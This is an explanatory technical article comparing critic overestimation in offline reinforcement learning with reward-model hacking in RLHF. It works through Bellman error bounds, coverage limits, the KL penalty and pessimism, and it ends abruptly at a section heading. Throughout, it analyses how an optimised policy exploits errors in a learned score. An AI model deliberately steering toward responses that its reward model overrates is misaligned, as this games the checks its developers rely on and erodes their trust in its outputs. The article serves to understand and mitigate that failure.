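# How critic exploitation in offline reinforcement learning differs from reward-model hacking in RLHF

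## Two learned scores and how a policy exploits them

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard version, the program acts, observes the reward that follows and adjusts. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) instead uses a fixed dataset of past decisions, with no new interaction during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's comparisons between pairs of answers. In both cases, engineers fit a model that scores possible behaviour and optimise the policy against that score.

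A learned score is always wrong somewhere, and optimisation tends to push the policy towards actions or responses that the score overrates. Offline RL researchers usually call this overestimation by the critic, the model that predicts future reward. In RLHF it is commonly called reward hacking or overoptimisation, the stage at which the learned score still rises while true quality falls. Whether a remedy for one should work for the other depends on how alike the two failures are.

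### Learning from logged decisions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hospital. The state s is what the records show about a patient at one moment, such as symptoms and test results. The action a is the test or treatment that the physician ordered. The reward r is a score for what followed, such as one point for each stable day, and s′ is the patient's next recorded state. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, so the policy has to learn from logged transitions (s, a, r, s′).

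The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The horizon, the number of decisions over which consequences add up, is roughly 1/(1−γ), or about 100 when γ is 0.99.

The critic Q(s, a) predicts this total for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The records do not contain the answer, because no physician ever followed the new policy. Training therefore relies on the Bellman backup, which sets the critic's target for each logged transition to

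Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Each update takes a transition from the dataset and finds the critic's highest value among the actions available in the next state s′. Discounting that value and adding the logged reward gives a target, and the update moves the critic's prediction for the original state and action towards it. This is repeated many times over the whole dataset. A common variant, the actor-critic method, replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that the current policy would choose, and alternates these critic updates with updates that shift the policy towards actions with high values. Both methods use bootstrapping, meaning that the target includes the critic's own prediction.

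This works in the ideal case, because each exact backup for a fixed policy shrinks the critic's largest error by at least a factor of γ, so repeating it leads to the right answer (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). Offline backups may not be exact, because the reward r and the next state s′ come from the records but the action a′ does not. Suppose that physicians only ever gave drug A or drug B to patients in state s′. A neural network critic will still output a number for drug C, and if that number is the highest, it goes into the target. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the problem to computing targets with the learned policy's actions while training the critic only on the actions in the data. States don't cause this problem during training, since every s′ in a backup is recorded, but they may later,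 when the finished policy leads patients into conditions that the records hardly cover.

### Learning from comparisons

An RLHF problem begins with a prompt x and two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer. The label does not record the reason, and a preference for accuracy, length or the polite caveat would have led to the same choice.

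Many thousands of such choices train a reward model r(x, y), which gives a response y a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, then

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If the two responses have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If y₁ scores one point higher, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the judge's actual choices. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can show that one response is better than another but not whether either is good.

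The language model is the policy, and the last stage changes it so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference policy, the model before optimisation. The penalty grows quickly when the policy often writes responses that the reference policy would almost never write. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that much research goes into how best to use a given "KL budget".

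Lambert also says this set-up differs from standard reinforcement learning in that it has no state transitions, because the prompt comes from a dataset and the response does not determine the next prompt. Another difference is that the reward is given for the whole response, usually without discounting. This is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one action per context and an immediate reward, and Jiang and Xie treat it as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one.

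Many RLHF systems also contain a value function, which resembles a critic, because the popular training algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses one. But its targets typically come from fresh samples of the current policy, and it serves as a baseline for judging each response, while the policy still maximises the reward model's score. Lambert describes the problem as closer to classic reinforcement learning when a language model works through a long task with tools such as a search engine, acting and observing many times before any reward arrives.

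The policy in RLHF writes new responses throughout training, but no human judges them unless someone pays for another round of labels. A run against a fixed reward model is therefore offline in the same sense as training on the hospital's records, because it gets no new evidence of how good the policy's choices are.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose ten responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, or about 3.2 points if there are a thousand responses. This bias comes from picking the maximum, since the reward model does not overrate responses on average.

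Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general version for responses that do differ in quality. Let the learned score equal true quality plus independent noise with mean zero, both normally distributed. The expected true quality of a response with a given score is then

average quality + (score − average quality) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

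If noise varies as much as quality does, we should expect a response that scores two points above average to be only one point better than average, with the other point due to noise.

The same arithmetic applies to a critic. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, observe that a critic's errors on unfamiliar actions need not be biased upwards, but that maximisation turns them into a persistent overestimate. In offline RL the maximum (or a policy trained to approximate it) is also part of the backup, so an overrated action both attracts the policy and raises the targets for the states that lead to it.

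In the formula above, this kind of selection still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score. In 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality first rose and then fell, so they concluded that well-behaved noise could not be the only cause. Lambert, writing in September 2026, still regards overoptimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

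A plausible candidate for the missing ingredient is movement. Optimisation does more than choose among familiar options; it shifts the policy towards inputs that nobody has checked, where errors may be much larger than on the training data and need not average out. This is extrapolation error. Fujimoto and colleagues trace it in offline RL to three causes:

- The data may contain nothing similar to the action in question.
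- The records may misstate how often each next state follows an action.
- Training gives most weight to actions that are common in the data, while the policy may depend on rare ones.

Like critics, reward models have problems with missing and rare examples. But when a response ends the episode, misjudged next states are not a problem because there is no next state.

With live interaction, overestimates tend to get corrected, because the policy tries the overrated action, receives a low reward, and the estimate drops. Fujimoto and colleagues even consider some overestimation useful in that setting, since it encourages exploration. Neither a fixed dataset nor a fixed set of comparisons allows this correction, so both fields try to limit how far the policy moves. Levine and colleagues describe offline RL methods that subtract a penalty for departing from the policy that produced the data, which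 is nearly the same as the KL penalty in RLHF. The two penalties also have a similar drawback, since staying close to the original behaviour rules out much of the possible improvement if that behaviour was poor.

### Gao's three gaps

The experiments in the 2022 paper used a gold reward model, a large model that stands in for human judges so that the true reward can be measured. When Leo Gao announced the paper on an online forum, Gao cautioned that this setup left out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao thought "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of specifying the right objective. A reader suggested that RLHF involves two levels of proxy, one more than ordinary supervised learning, and Gao replied that there are three. The table lists these three levels alongside their nearest counterparts in offline RL.

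| Gap | In RLHF | In offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| Training data versus new inputs | The policy writes responses unlike those that judges compared | The policy picks actions that are rare or absent in the records |
| Labels versus the model fitted to them | The reward model does not reproduce the judges' choices perfectly | The critic does not match its targets, and the targets contain its own predictions |
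| Human intent versus labels | Judges choose what looks good to them, which may not be what they want | Normally none: the logged reward counts as the truth |

The gap between training data and new inputs affects critics in almost the same way as reward models, but the fitting gap is more complicated for critics. A reward model that reproduced every label would at least agree with the judges on those examples, whereas a critic can match all its targets and still be badly wrong, because part of each target is the critic's own output.

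Offline RL theory usually assumes there is no gap between intent and labels. Jiang and Xie, like most theorists, define the reward in the data as r = R(s, a), the true reward of the problem. This is reasonable for a simulated robot whose reward is the distance it covers. For the hospital it is a convention, because someone decided that stable days are worth points. A policy that sedates patients to keep their readings steady would score well even under a perfectly accurate critic. The fields therefore differ partly in how researchers pose their problems, and an offline RL project with a badly chosen reward has the same gap as RLHF.

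The reader had also proposed regularisation, which means favouring simpler models, as a general cure. Gao agreed that it probably helps a lot, but thought it fails if the data are faulty or the simplest pattern that fits them is a bad one. Label bias is a systematic gap between what judges choose and what they would choose if well informed. Collecting more labels does not remove it, so it is a more serious problem than random disagreement among judges, which tends to cancel out.

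### Two claims that could be wrong

Two differences between the fields seem to follow. The first, the compounding claim, is that a critic's errors compound through repeated Bellman backups, while most RLHF scores a whole response once, so errors can't compound in this way. The second, the label claim, is that broader data reduces a critic's errors but doesn't remove the mistakes in human judgment that a reward model has accurately learned.

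The claim that errors compound would fail if critics were just as wrong on one-step problems, or if single-step reward models proved equally exploitable in practice. It may also hold only under some conditions. Levine and colleagues expect that errors should not accumulate as long as every action in the backups resembles the data. Much of the problem would then come not from bootstrapping but from poor coverage, meaning that the data do not represent well the actions that the optimised policy will choose. Long tool-use tasks provide a further test, because they can have many steps and a single reward at the end. If failures there increase with length even though no critic uses bootstrapping, the number of steps matters in its own right.

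The word "wider" is important to the label claim, because more data of the same kind may help little. In a 2019 experiment that Levine and colleagues reproduce, larger samples generally did not stop a critic-trained policy from deteriorating, and *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still states that vast amounts of data reduce overestimation only slightly. A critic that stayed wrong despite data that covered all the relevant actions would count against the claim. So would evidence that label bias is too small, compared with extrapolation error, to matter in deployed systems.

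No single kind of evidence can settle both claims. Theorems establish how fast errors can grow and which errors must vanish with unlimited data, but they usually describe the worst case and do not show how large the errors are in trained networks. In simulated environments, experimenters can vary the horizon and the data, and can compare a critic's prediction directly with the return the policy earns. But a simulator's reward is correct by definition, so these experiments cannot reveal errors in the reward itself. Experiments with a gold reward model have the same limit, so a finding that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation there is evidence about extrapolation and fitting, not human misjudgment. Only studies of people can detect label bias, and they need a standard better than ordinary judgment, such as judges who know the correct answer.

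Trials of offline RL remedies in RLHF give indirect evidence of how much reward-model hacking comes from extrapolation error. One remedy, an uncertainty penalty, lowers a score where several reward models disagree. It can catch errors that differ from model to model, but not a mistake that all the models learned from the same judges, because they will agree on it. Success with the penalty therefore suggests that extrapolation error caused much of the hacking, but failure is harder to interpret because a poor estimate of uncertainty could also cause it.

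## Theory: how errors grow with the horizon

### How one error enters the next target

Suppose the hospital's rewards are at most one point a day and γ = 0.99, so a patient's discounted total lies between 0 and 100. In state s′, drugs A, B and C are equally good, but the critic overrates drug C by 5 points. The backup for the preceding state s picks C, so the target for s is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 points too high. Once the critic has learned this target, the target for the state before s is 4.90 points too high. Fifty states before s′, the error is still about 3 points.

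Underestimates spread less easily. If the critic underrates drug C, the maximum comes from A or B and the target is correct. Q-learning, the basic algorithm built on these backups, sometimes learns unrealistically high values, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) attributes to this preference for overestimated values.

Each round of fitting also adds some error of its own. Let ε be the largest error that any one round introduces, and let Eₖ be the critic's largest error after k rounds. The inherited error shrinks by a factor of γ, so

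Eₖ₊₁ ≤ γEₖ + ε

Each round of critic training can add a new error of up to ε to γEₖ, the discounted error from the previous round. Over many rounds, the total error can reach ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99. Reward-model training has no term like γEₖ because its target is the judge's recorded choice, which does not change when the reward model does.

### The classical bound

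An inflated critic does harm only when it changes a decision. Let V(s) be the value the critic assigns to state s, and let δ be the largest error in V. The policy looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest r + γV(s′). Let L be the most reward this policy can lose from any starting state, compared with the best possible policy.

It may overrate the action it takes by γδ and underrate the best action by γδ, so a wrong choice costs up to 2γδ. In the next state it faces another decision and may lose up to L again, discounted by γ. Therefore

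L ≤ 2γδ + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this inequality to Singh and Yee (1994) and points out that a 1% error in the values allows a loss of up to 198%, the figure for γ = 0.99. If V comes from repeated backups, δ can be as large as ε/(1−γ), and the bound becomes

L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)²

Munos (2007) gives a short proof along these lines in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*. The result is older, and *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) traces it to a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis.

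In a one-step problem, only one choice contributes to the loss. A reward model with errors of at most ε may overrate the chosen response by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. At γ = 0.99, the bound for the many-step problem is 19,800ε.

The classical formula gives zero when γ = 0 because it assumes that the policy has access to the immediate rewards. A critic Q(s, a) has to predict those too, so the same argument gives 2ε/(1−γ)², which is 20,000ε at γ = 0.99 and 2ε at γ = 0.

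This bound contains two factors of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). One comes from bootstrapping, and the other arises because the policy acts on the same wrong values in state after state. Scherrer (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, separates the two by rotating through the policies from all earlier rounds instead of repeating the last one, which removes one factor from the guarantee. At γ = 0.99, compounding through bootstrapping therefore accounts for a factor of about 100, and repeated decisions account for the other 100.

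The bound is nearly useless for predicting the actual loss. With values between 0 and 100 and ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of up to 1,980 points, though no policy can lose more than 100. The one-step bound for the same ε is 0.2 points, which is small enough to be informative.

Even so, no general argument could improve the classical bound much, because Scherrer constructed an example that reaches it. The example is a chain of states in which every move has zero reward, except that in one state the policy can choose to stay put and take a penalty. Each backup introduces an error in a single state, the next one along the chain, where it adds to the error carried over from the previous state. Once the accumulated error reaches the state with the choice, moving on looks as bad as staying. If the chain is long and γ is 0.99, errors of only 0.01 are enough for the policy to stay and lose about 0.99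 points at every step, or 99 points in total. For the loss to be this large, the error in every backup must fall on the one state where it adds to the earlier errors.

Munos's more practical objection is that training usually minimises the average error on the data, while ε is the largest error in any state. He replaces ε with an average error multiplied by a coefficient that compares the states a policy may reach with those in the training data, which brings coverage into the theory. Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) later showed that the loss depends on an average of the squared mismatch, where earlier results had used the largest mismatch. They also found that errors from the last few rounds of backups matter most, as one would expect if older errors shrink by a factor of γ with each round.

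### Ten equally good actions

In a more typical case, the errors are random rather than chosen to do the most harm. Suppose values again run from 0 to 100, every state has ten equally good actions, and the errors in the actions' scores are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.

In a one-step problem, the highest score is too high by about 0.154 points on average. This is a tenth of the bias in the earlier example of ten responses, because the errors there were ten times as large. The error happens only once, and so small a bias hardly matters out of 100 points.

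A critic takes the same maximum inside every target. If its values are already too high by b on average, the next target is too high by γ(b + 0.154). The bias stops growing when

b = γ(b + 0.154)

At γ = 0.99, this gives a bias of about 15.2 points. The bias starts at zero and reaches about 1.5 points after ten backups and 9.7 after a hundred. The errors in each fit are as small as in the one-step problem, but the resulting bias is about a hundred times larger.

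A general identity in the survey by Jiang and Xie explains the number. A critic's overestimate of a policy's total reward equals 1/(1−γ) times the average error of a single backup over the states and actions that the policy visits. Positive and negative errors cancel in this average, so unbiased errors tend to average close to zero for a policy chosen in advance. When the policy picks the highest-valued action, the errors at the actions it visits average +0.154, and the prediction for its chosen action is too high by 100 times that, or 15.4 points.

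Several assumptions make the overestimation in this example large. If one action were better than the rest by a full point, it would nearly always have the highest estimate, and taking the maximum would add almost no overestimation. A neural network's errors are also rarely independent, since its estimates for similar actions tend to be wrong in the same way, and an error shared by all ten actions doesn't affect which one has the highest estimate. The example also assumes that the task never ends and that every state has ten actions of similar value.

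It also assumes that the same critic both picks the action and estimates its value. Double Q-learning trains two critics, using one to pick the action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors were fully independent, the 0.154 would disappear. In the version most used with neural networks, the second critic is an older copy of the first, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the fix as partial. The example is too optimistic in giving unfamiliar actions the same small, unbiased errors as familiar ones.

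The bias of 15.2 points also does not harm the policy here, because it is the same for every action and so does not change their ranking, and all the actions were equally good. Bias starts to harm the policy when it hides a real difference between actions. According to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Thrun and Schwartz proved in 1993 that if the overestimate in each backup is γc, Q-learning fails to find the best policy when γ > 1/(1+c).

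To see why, suppose the only reward is one point for reaching a goal. The state next to the goal is worth 1, and the state before it should be worth γ, but the critic gives it γ(1+c). If γ(1+c) is more than 1, the state further from the goal looks better than the closer one. In the ten-action example, this happens with any prize worth less than 15.2 points. A one-step problem cannot fail in this way, because no state is further from the reward than another.

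### When good data are not enough

The analysis so far assumes that ε is small. Enough varied data and a model that can represent the right answer usually justify this assumption in supervised learning, such as fitting a reward model, but they don't justify it for critics. Jiang and Xie restate a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, who showed that repeated backups can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter model that can represent the exact answer.

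In a simple two-state example, the first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The critic has one adjustable number w, and it predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second. The correct value is w = 0. At each backup, the target for both states is 2γw, which the critic cannot match in both states unless w is zero. If the data contain the two states equally often, the least-squares fit multiplies w by 1.2γ. At γ = 0.99, w grows by about 19% per backup and is roughly 5,500 times its starting value after fifty backups. In a one-step problem, where the targets are the zero rewards themselves, the same model would reach w = 0 in a single fit.

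Nothing in this example is missing from the data, and there is no maximum to exploit. It is therefore an exception to Levine and colleagues' expectation that errors should not accumulate when every action in the backups resembles the data. The result also depends on how often each state appears in the data. A policy that starts in the first state spends nearly all its time in the second. If the data had the same proportions, about 1 to 99, w would shrink towards zero.

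The critic lacks Bellman completeness. A family of critics is complete if applying a backup to any member gives another member. In the example, a backup turns the values (w, 2w) into two equal values, which lie outside the family. Jiang and Xie point out that a larger model may make the problem worse, because the backup of every added function must also be in the family. A reward model does not need completeness, since its targets do not depend on its own output.

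Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) showed in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that an algorithm that does without completeness needs more than good coverage of the features. They describe each state and action by d numerical features, assume that a weighted sum of the features gives the true value of every policy, and let the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. With one decision, ordinary regression learns the weights from a modest number of samples, but with H decisions, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. For ten features, that is about 10 million samples at H = 10 and 10¹⁴ at H = 20.

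This happens because the critic extrapolates at every step. Suppose each recorded action involves only one feature, while the policy always moves into a state that mixes all d features, each with a weight of 1/√d. If the critic overrates every feature by a small amount, it overrates the mixture by √d times as much. That larger error goes into the targets for the previous step. With four features, the error doubles each time and grows a millionfold after twenty steps. The classical bound does not rule this out, because its ε is the largest error in any state, including states the data never contain.

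The hard cases of Wang and colleagues have only two actions and few states. They arise even when the task is just to evaluate a fixed policy, so removing the maximum would not help.

Their coverage condition concerns features, so the data may still lack states that policies reach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) rules this out by requiring that no policy reaches any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as the data contain it. The learner also gets just two candidate value functions, which include the true values of every policy. In a one-step problem, telling two candidates apart with such data would be easy. With several steps, any algorithm may need on the order of S^(1/3) samples to avoid losing a constant share of the achievable reward, where S is the number of states and can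 be arbitrarily large.

The difficulty arises because the dataset in the proof is too broad. It includes states that no policy can reach, and in a large state space these states create misleading correlations that hide which actions lead where. Foster and colleagues also proved a version in which the data come only from real policies. The number of samples must then grow with a power of the number of states, or else exponentially with either the horizon or the coverage coefficient. The first result holds with only three decisions, so learning already becomes harder when the horizon grows from one step to a few.

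*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) assumes completeness but weakens the coverage requirement, so that the data need to cover only the best policy. This is more realistic, because few datasets cover everything that any policy might do. In the paper's counterexample, the learner first chooses between two actions, each leading to a different large group of intermediate states. One group leads to a state B, where the recorded action earns a reward of 1. The other leads to a state A, where earning the same reward requires an action that never appears in the data.

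A perfect critic gives every intermediate state a value of 1, because the best policy earns 1 from any of them. But the learner can finish only the route through B, so it has to find out which first action leads there. The correct action is also more likely, by a small amount Δ, to give an immediate reward, and detecting this difference takes about 1/Δ² samples. The learner could instead match a record that ends in an intermediate state with another that begins there, but when there are many such states, the same one seldom appears twice. Complete trajectories would solve the matching problem, although Liu and colleagues have another construction for which even these are not enough.

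The learner cannot tell which policy is safe even though the critic is almost exactly right, so this failure has little to do with inflated values. Liu and colleagues find that the problem becomes manageable if the best action is clearly better than the alternatives, or if a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, as the KL penalty does in RLHF.

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) collects both positive and negative results. The table lists some of these results, and "enough" in it means that the number of samples does not become unmanageably large as the horizon or the number of states grows.

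| What the model can represent | What the data cover | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward, in a one-step problem | All feature directions | Yes (Wang and colleagues) |
| The true values of every policy | All feature directions | No (Wang and colleagues) |
| The true values of every policy | Every reachable state and action, as separate transitions | No (Foster and colleagues) |
| The true values of every policy, with a linear critic | Every reachable state and action, as whole trajectories | Yes (Che) |
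| The result of every backup | Every reachable state and action | Yes (Che) |
| The optimal values and the result of every backup | Only what the best policy does | No (Liu and colleagues) |

All the negative entries describe the hardest problem that fits the assumptions. A real task in a hospital or on a robot may be far easier, and only measurements of trained critics can show how often values diverge in practice.

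### What the one-step description of RLHF removes

None of these lower bounds applies if RLHF is a one-step problem. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also treats it as one. PPO's value function predicts future reward at every token (a word or part of a word), but it serves mainly as a baseline, so it does not make RLHF a multi-step problem.

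PPO samples a response, scores it with the reward model and compares the score with the value function's prediction at each token. If the score is higher than predicted, PPO makes the tokens more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. If the value function is ten points too high for some prompt, every response to that prompt falls ten points lower relative to the prediction, and their order does not change. A baseline like this, which does not depend on the chosen token, mainly reduces noise. It does not change the average direction of the update, because raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount.

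Many implementations bootstrap to some extent, computing part of this comparison from the value function's own predictions at later tokens. An error can therefore pass from one token to an earlier one and bias the update. But fresh samples keep correcting these predictions, and no target contains a maximum over untried tokens. A poor value function can slow or destabilize training, but it cannot raise the reward model's score for a bad response.

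Other methods train no value function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Both still favour responses that the reward model overrates, so reward-model hacking does not need a bootstrapped critic. The compounding claim holds in this respect, because the reward model is never trained on its own scores.

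However, the contrast between 19,800 and 2 assumes the same ε in both settings. In RLHF, ε is the largest error on any response the policy might write, and any set of comparisons covers only a tiny fraction of those responses. A reward model that is badly wrong about some unusual responses can do as much damage in one step as a critic with small errors does over a hundred steps.

The optimiser also has its own way of magnifying errors. With the KL penalty, Shi and colleagues note, the ideal policy writes a response y with probability proportional to

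π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates a response by one point, the response gets about 22,000 times the weight it should have, so a response that the reference policy would almost never write can become common. The loss still cannot exceed 2ε, but the policy becomes much more likely to produce the responses on which the error is largest. This amplification depends on β, not on the number of steps.

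### Response length as a coverage problem

A response can also be viewed as a sequence of decisions, one per token. Suppose that optimisation makes every token of a 500-token response 5% more likely, from 0.60 to 0.63, for instance. Each change is small, but the whole response becomes 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁰, times as likely. If the human comparisons used responses from the reference policy, this response is about 40 billion times less likely to appear in a sample from that policy than in one of the same size from the new policy.

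Jiang and Xie call the corresponding problem in offline RL the "curse of horizon". One can estimate a new policy's performance without a critic or bootstrapping by reweighting recorded trajectories according to how much more likely the new policy makes them. But if the probability ratio at each step can be as high as C, a trajectory's weight over H steps can reach C^H, and so can the number of trajectories needed, up to a constant. The method works only if C is very close to 1. For example, a ratio of 1.002 per token over 500 tokens gives a total ratio of less than 3.

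PPO handles these ratios one token at a time, so it never computes their enormous product. The KL divergence still reflects that product because it adds up over tokens. If the response above is typical of the new policy, the divergence is only about 0.05 per token but about 24 for the whole response. Best-of-N keeps the best of N samples, which can make a response at most N times as likely, however long it is. Choosing from a thousand samples therefore moves the policy much less from the data than a modest change to every token does.

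In many control problems, a critic avoids the curse of horizon. Jiang and Xie give the example of a problem with one state and two actions, where the number of action sequences grows exponentially but a small dataset is enough to learn what each action does. All the sequences pass through the same state, so the data need to cover only that state and its actions. In text generation, however, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so two responses that differ in their third word never reach the same state again. Covering every state and action would therefore mean covering every response, and a bootstrapped critic would have the same trouble with length as a reward model.

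The ratio of 4 × 10¹⁰ may still exaggerate the danger. A reward model can score a response correctly even if that response was not in its training data. If the score depends on a limited number of features, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, the data only have to cover those features. Jiang and Xie show that this kind of coverage can be good even when the probability ratio is infinite. The result of Wang and colleagues implies that covering the features is enough when there is a single step, provided that the features determine what the judges prefer. With many steps, a critic could still need exponentially many samples under the same conditions.

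This condition is hard to check. Features that predict judges' choices among ordinary responses may no longer predict them among responses from an optimised policy. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to answers with a polite caveat may also give a high score to an answer that contains little else.

The one-step description therefore removes the inherited error in the critic's targets, the need for Bellman completeness, and the need to learn what follows an action, since each new token is simply appended to the text. The shift away from the data remains. It no longer builds up in the targets, but it still affects the size of ε and can grow exponentially with the length of the response. If a model works through many turns with tools or a user, the next state is uncertain again because the model cannot predict the replies.

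## Theory: which errors more data can remove

The bounds so far treat ε, the error in a learned score, as a single number. Whether more data will reduce it depends on where the error comes from. For a reward model, we can separate the sources by defining four scores for a response y, all measured relative to the same reference response:

- r\*(y) is the score that the choices of well-informed judges would imply.
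- r_J(y) is the score that best describes the choices of the actual judges.
- r_M(y) is the closest the model can come to r_J with unlimited comparisons.
- r̂(y) is the score the model learns from the comparisons it has.

The total error is then

r̂ − r\* = (r̂ − r_M) + (r_M − r_J) + (r_J − r\*)

The three differences are sampling error, model misfit and label bias. A critic's error can be split the same way, with logged rewards in place of the judges' choices. Extrapolation error consists of sampling error and misfit on inputs that the data hardly contain, so it is not a fourth source.

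| Error | More data of the same kind | Data on responses that the optimised policy writes | Better-informed judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Shrinks, but slowly for rare comparisons | Shrinks where the policy needs it | Little change |
| Model misfit | Stays | Shrinks on those responses, may grow on others | Little change |
| Label bias | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |

### One unlucky comparison

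Sampling error shrinks quickly for pairs that judges compare often. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is at most 0.005. But judges compare some pairs far less often. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response loses that single comparison 27% of the time. If it does, raising the third response's score always improves the fit, because no other label contradicts it. Full training therefore raises that score without limit, though the true score is 0. A KL penalty cannot outweigh such a score unless the reference policy gives the response zero probability.

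Zhu and colleagues restate a standard theorem: if each pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons, the learned scores converge to the true ones as the labels accumulate. But no fixed number of labels is enough for every problem. Suppose each of n comparisons has a 1-in-n chance of being the rare pair. That pair then appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and the wrong response wins in 27% of those cases, so the chance of this failure is about 10% however large n is.

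Each of the three responses has its own adjustable score, so the model can represent the true scores. The labels also follow those scores, which leaves only sampling error. Real datasets seldom repeat a comparison, so a reward model avoids this error only to the extent that responses share features.

### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

Offline RL has a well-developed answer to sampling error called pessimism, which means optimising a lower estimate of value that is consistent with the data instead of the best estimate. Suppose hospital records cover ten drugs, each with a single immediate reward whose standard deviation is one point. Drug A has a true average of 0.5 and 1,000 records. The other nine have a true average of zero and one record each. If we pick the drug with the highest observed average, we choose one of those nine about 96% of the time, because at least one of nine single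 measurements nearly always exceeds 0.5.

Subtracting two standard errors from each average lowers Drug A's by 0.06 points and the others' by two points, so the chance of a wrong choice falls to about 6%.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) distinguishes spurious correlation, the bias that comes from picking the highest estimate, from intrinsic uncertainty, which comes from a shortage of data about the best policy. Pessimism removes the spurious correlation, but no method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty.

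Jiang and Xie give a short proof for one-step problems. Let R(a) be the true average reward of action a, and R⁻(a) a lower bound on it. Let a\* be the best action and â the action with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds are valid, then

R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a\*)

The true reward of â is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of a\*. The loss R(a\*) − R(â) is therefore at most R(a\*) − R⁻(a\*), the amount by which the lower bound understates the best action's reward. For drug A, this is at most four standard errors, or about 0.13 points.

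This result does not involve the nine drugs with one record each. Theorists call the condition single-policy coverage, because the data need to cover only the best policy. A method that picks the policy with the highest estimate needs good data on every policy it might choose. If the data don't cover the best policy, we can replace a\* with a good, well-recorded alternative, and the same proof shows that the pessimistic choice will be nearly as good as that alternative.

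The bounds must all hold at once, so the penalty has to grow with the number of options. With 99 poorly tested drugs instead of nine, a penalty of two standard errors would fail about half the time.

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to H decisions. Their algorithm starts at the last decision and works backwards. At each one it carries out a Bellman backup and subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) that is at least as large as the likely error of that backup. The loss is then at most

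2 × E[Γ(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ(s_H, a_H)]

where the average is over the states and actions of the best policy. Because the algorithm subtracts the penalty before it computes the next target, overestimates do not pass from one decision to the one before. Errors still add up over the horizon, but only those along the best policy's path count.

If rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and K recorded trajectories cover the best policy well, the loss is guaranteed to be at most proportional to H²/√K, where H is the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon therefore takes about sixteen times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. The linearity assumption is stronger than Bellman completeness, so this result does not conflict with the finding of Liu, Snyder and Wei that completeness and coverage of the best policy may not be enough.

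The proof also requires what Jin and colleagues call compliance, meaning that the recorded rewards and next states come from the real problem. Whoever collected the data may have chosen the actions in any way, even to mislead the learner.

### Pessimism with a reward model

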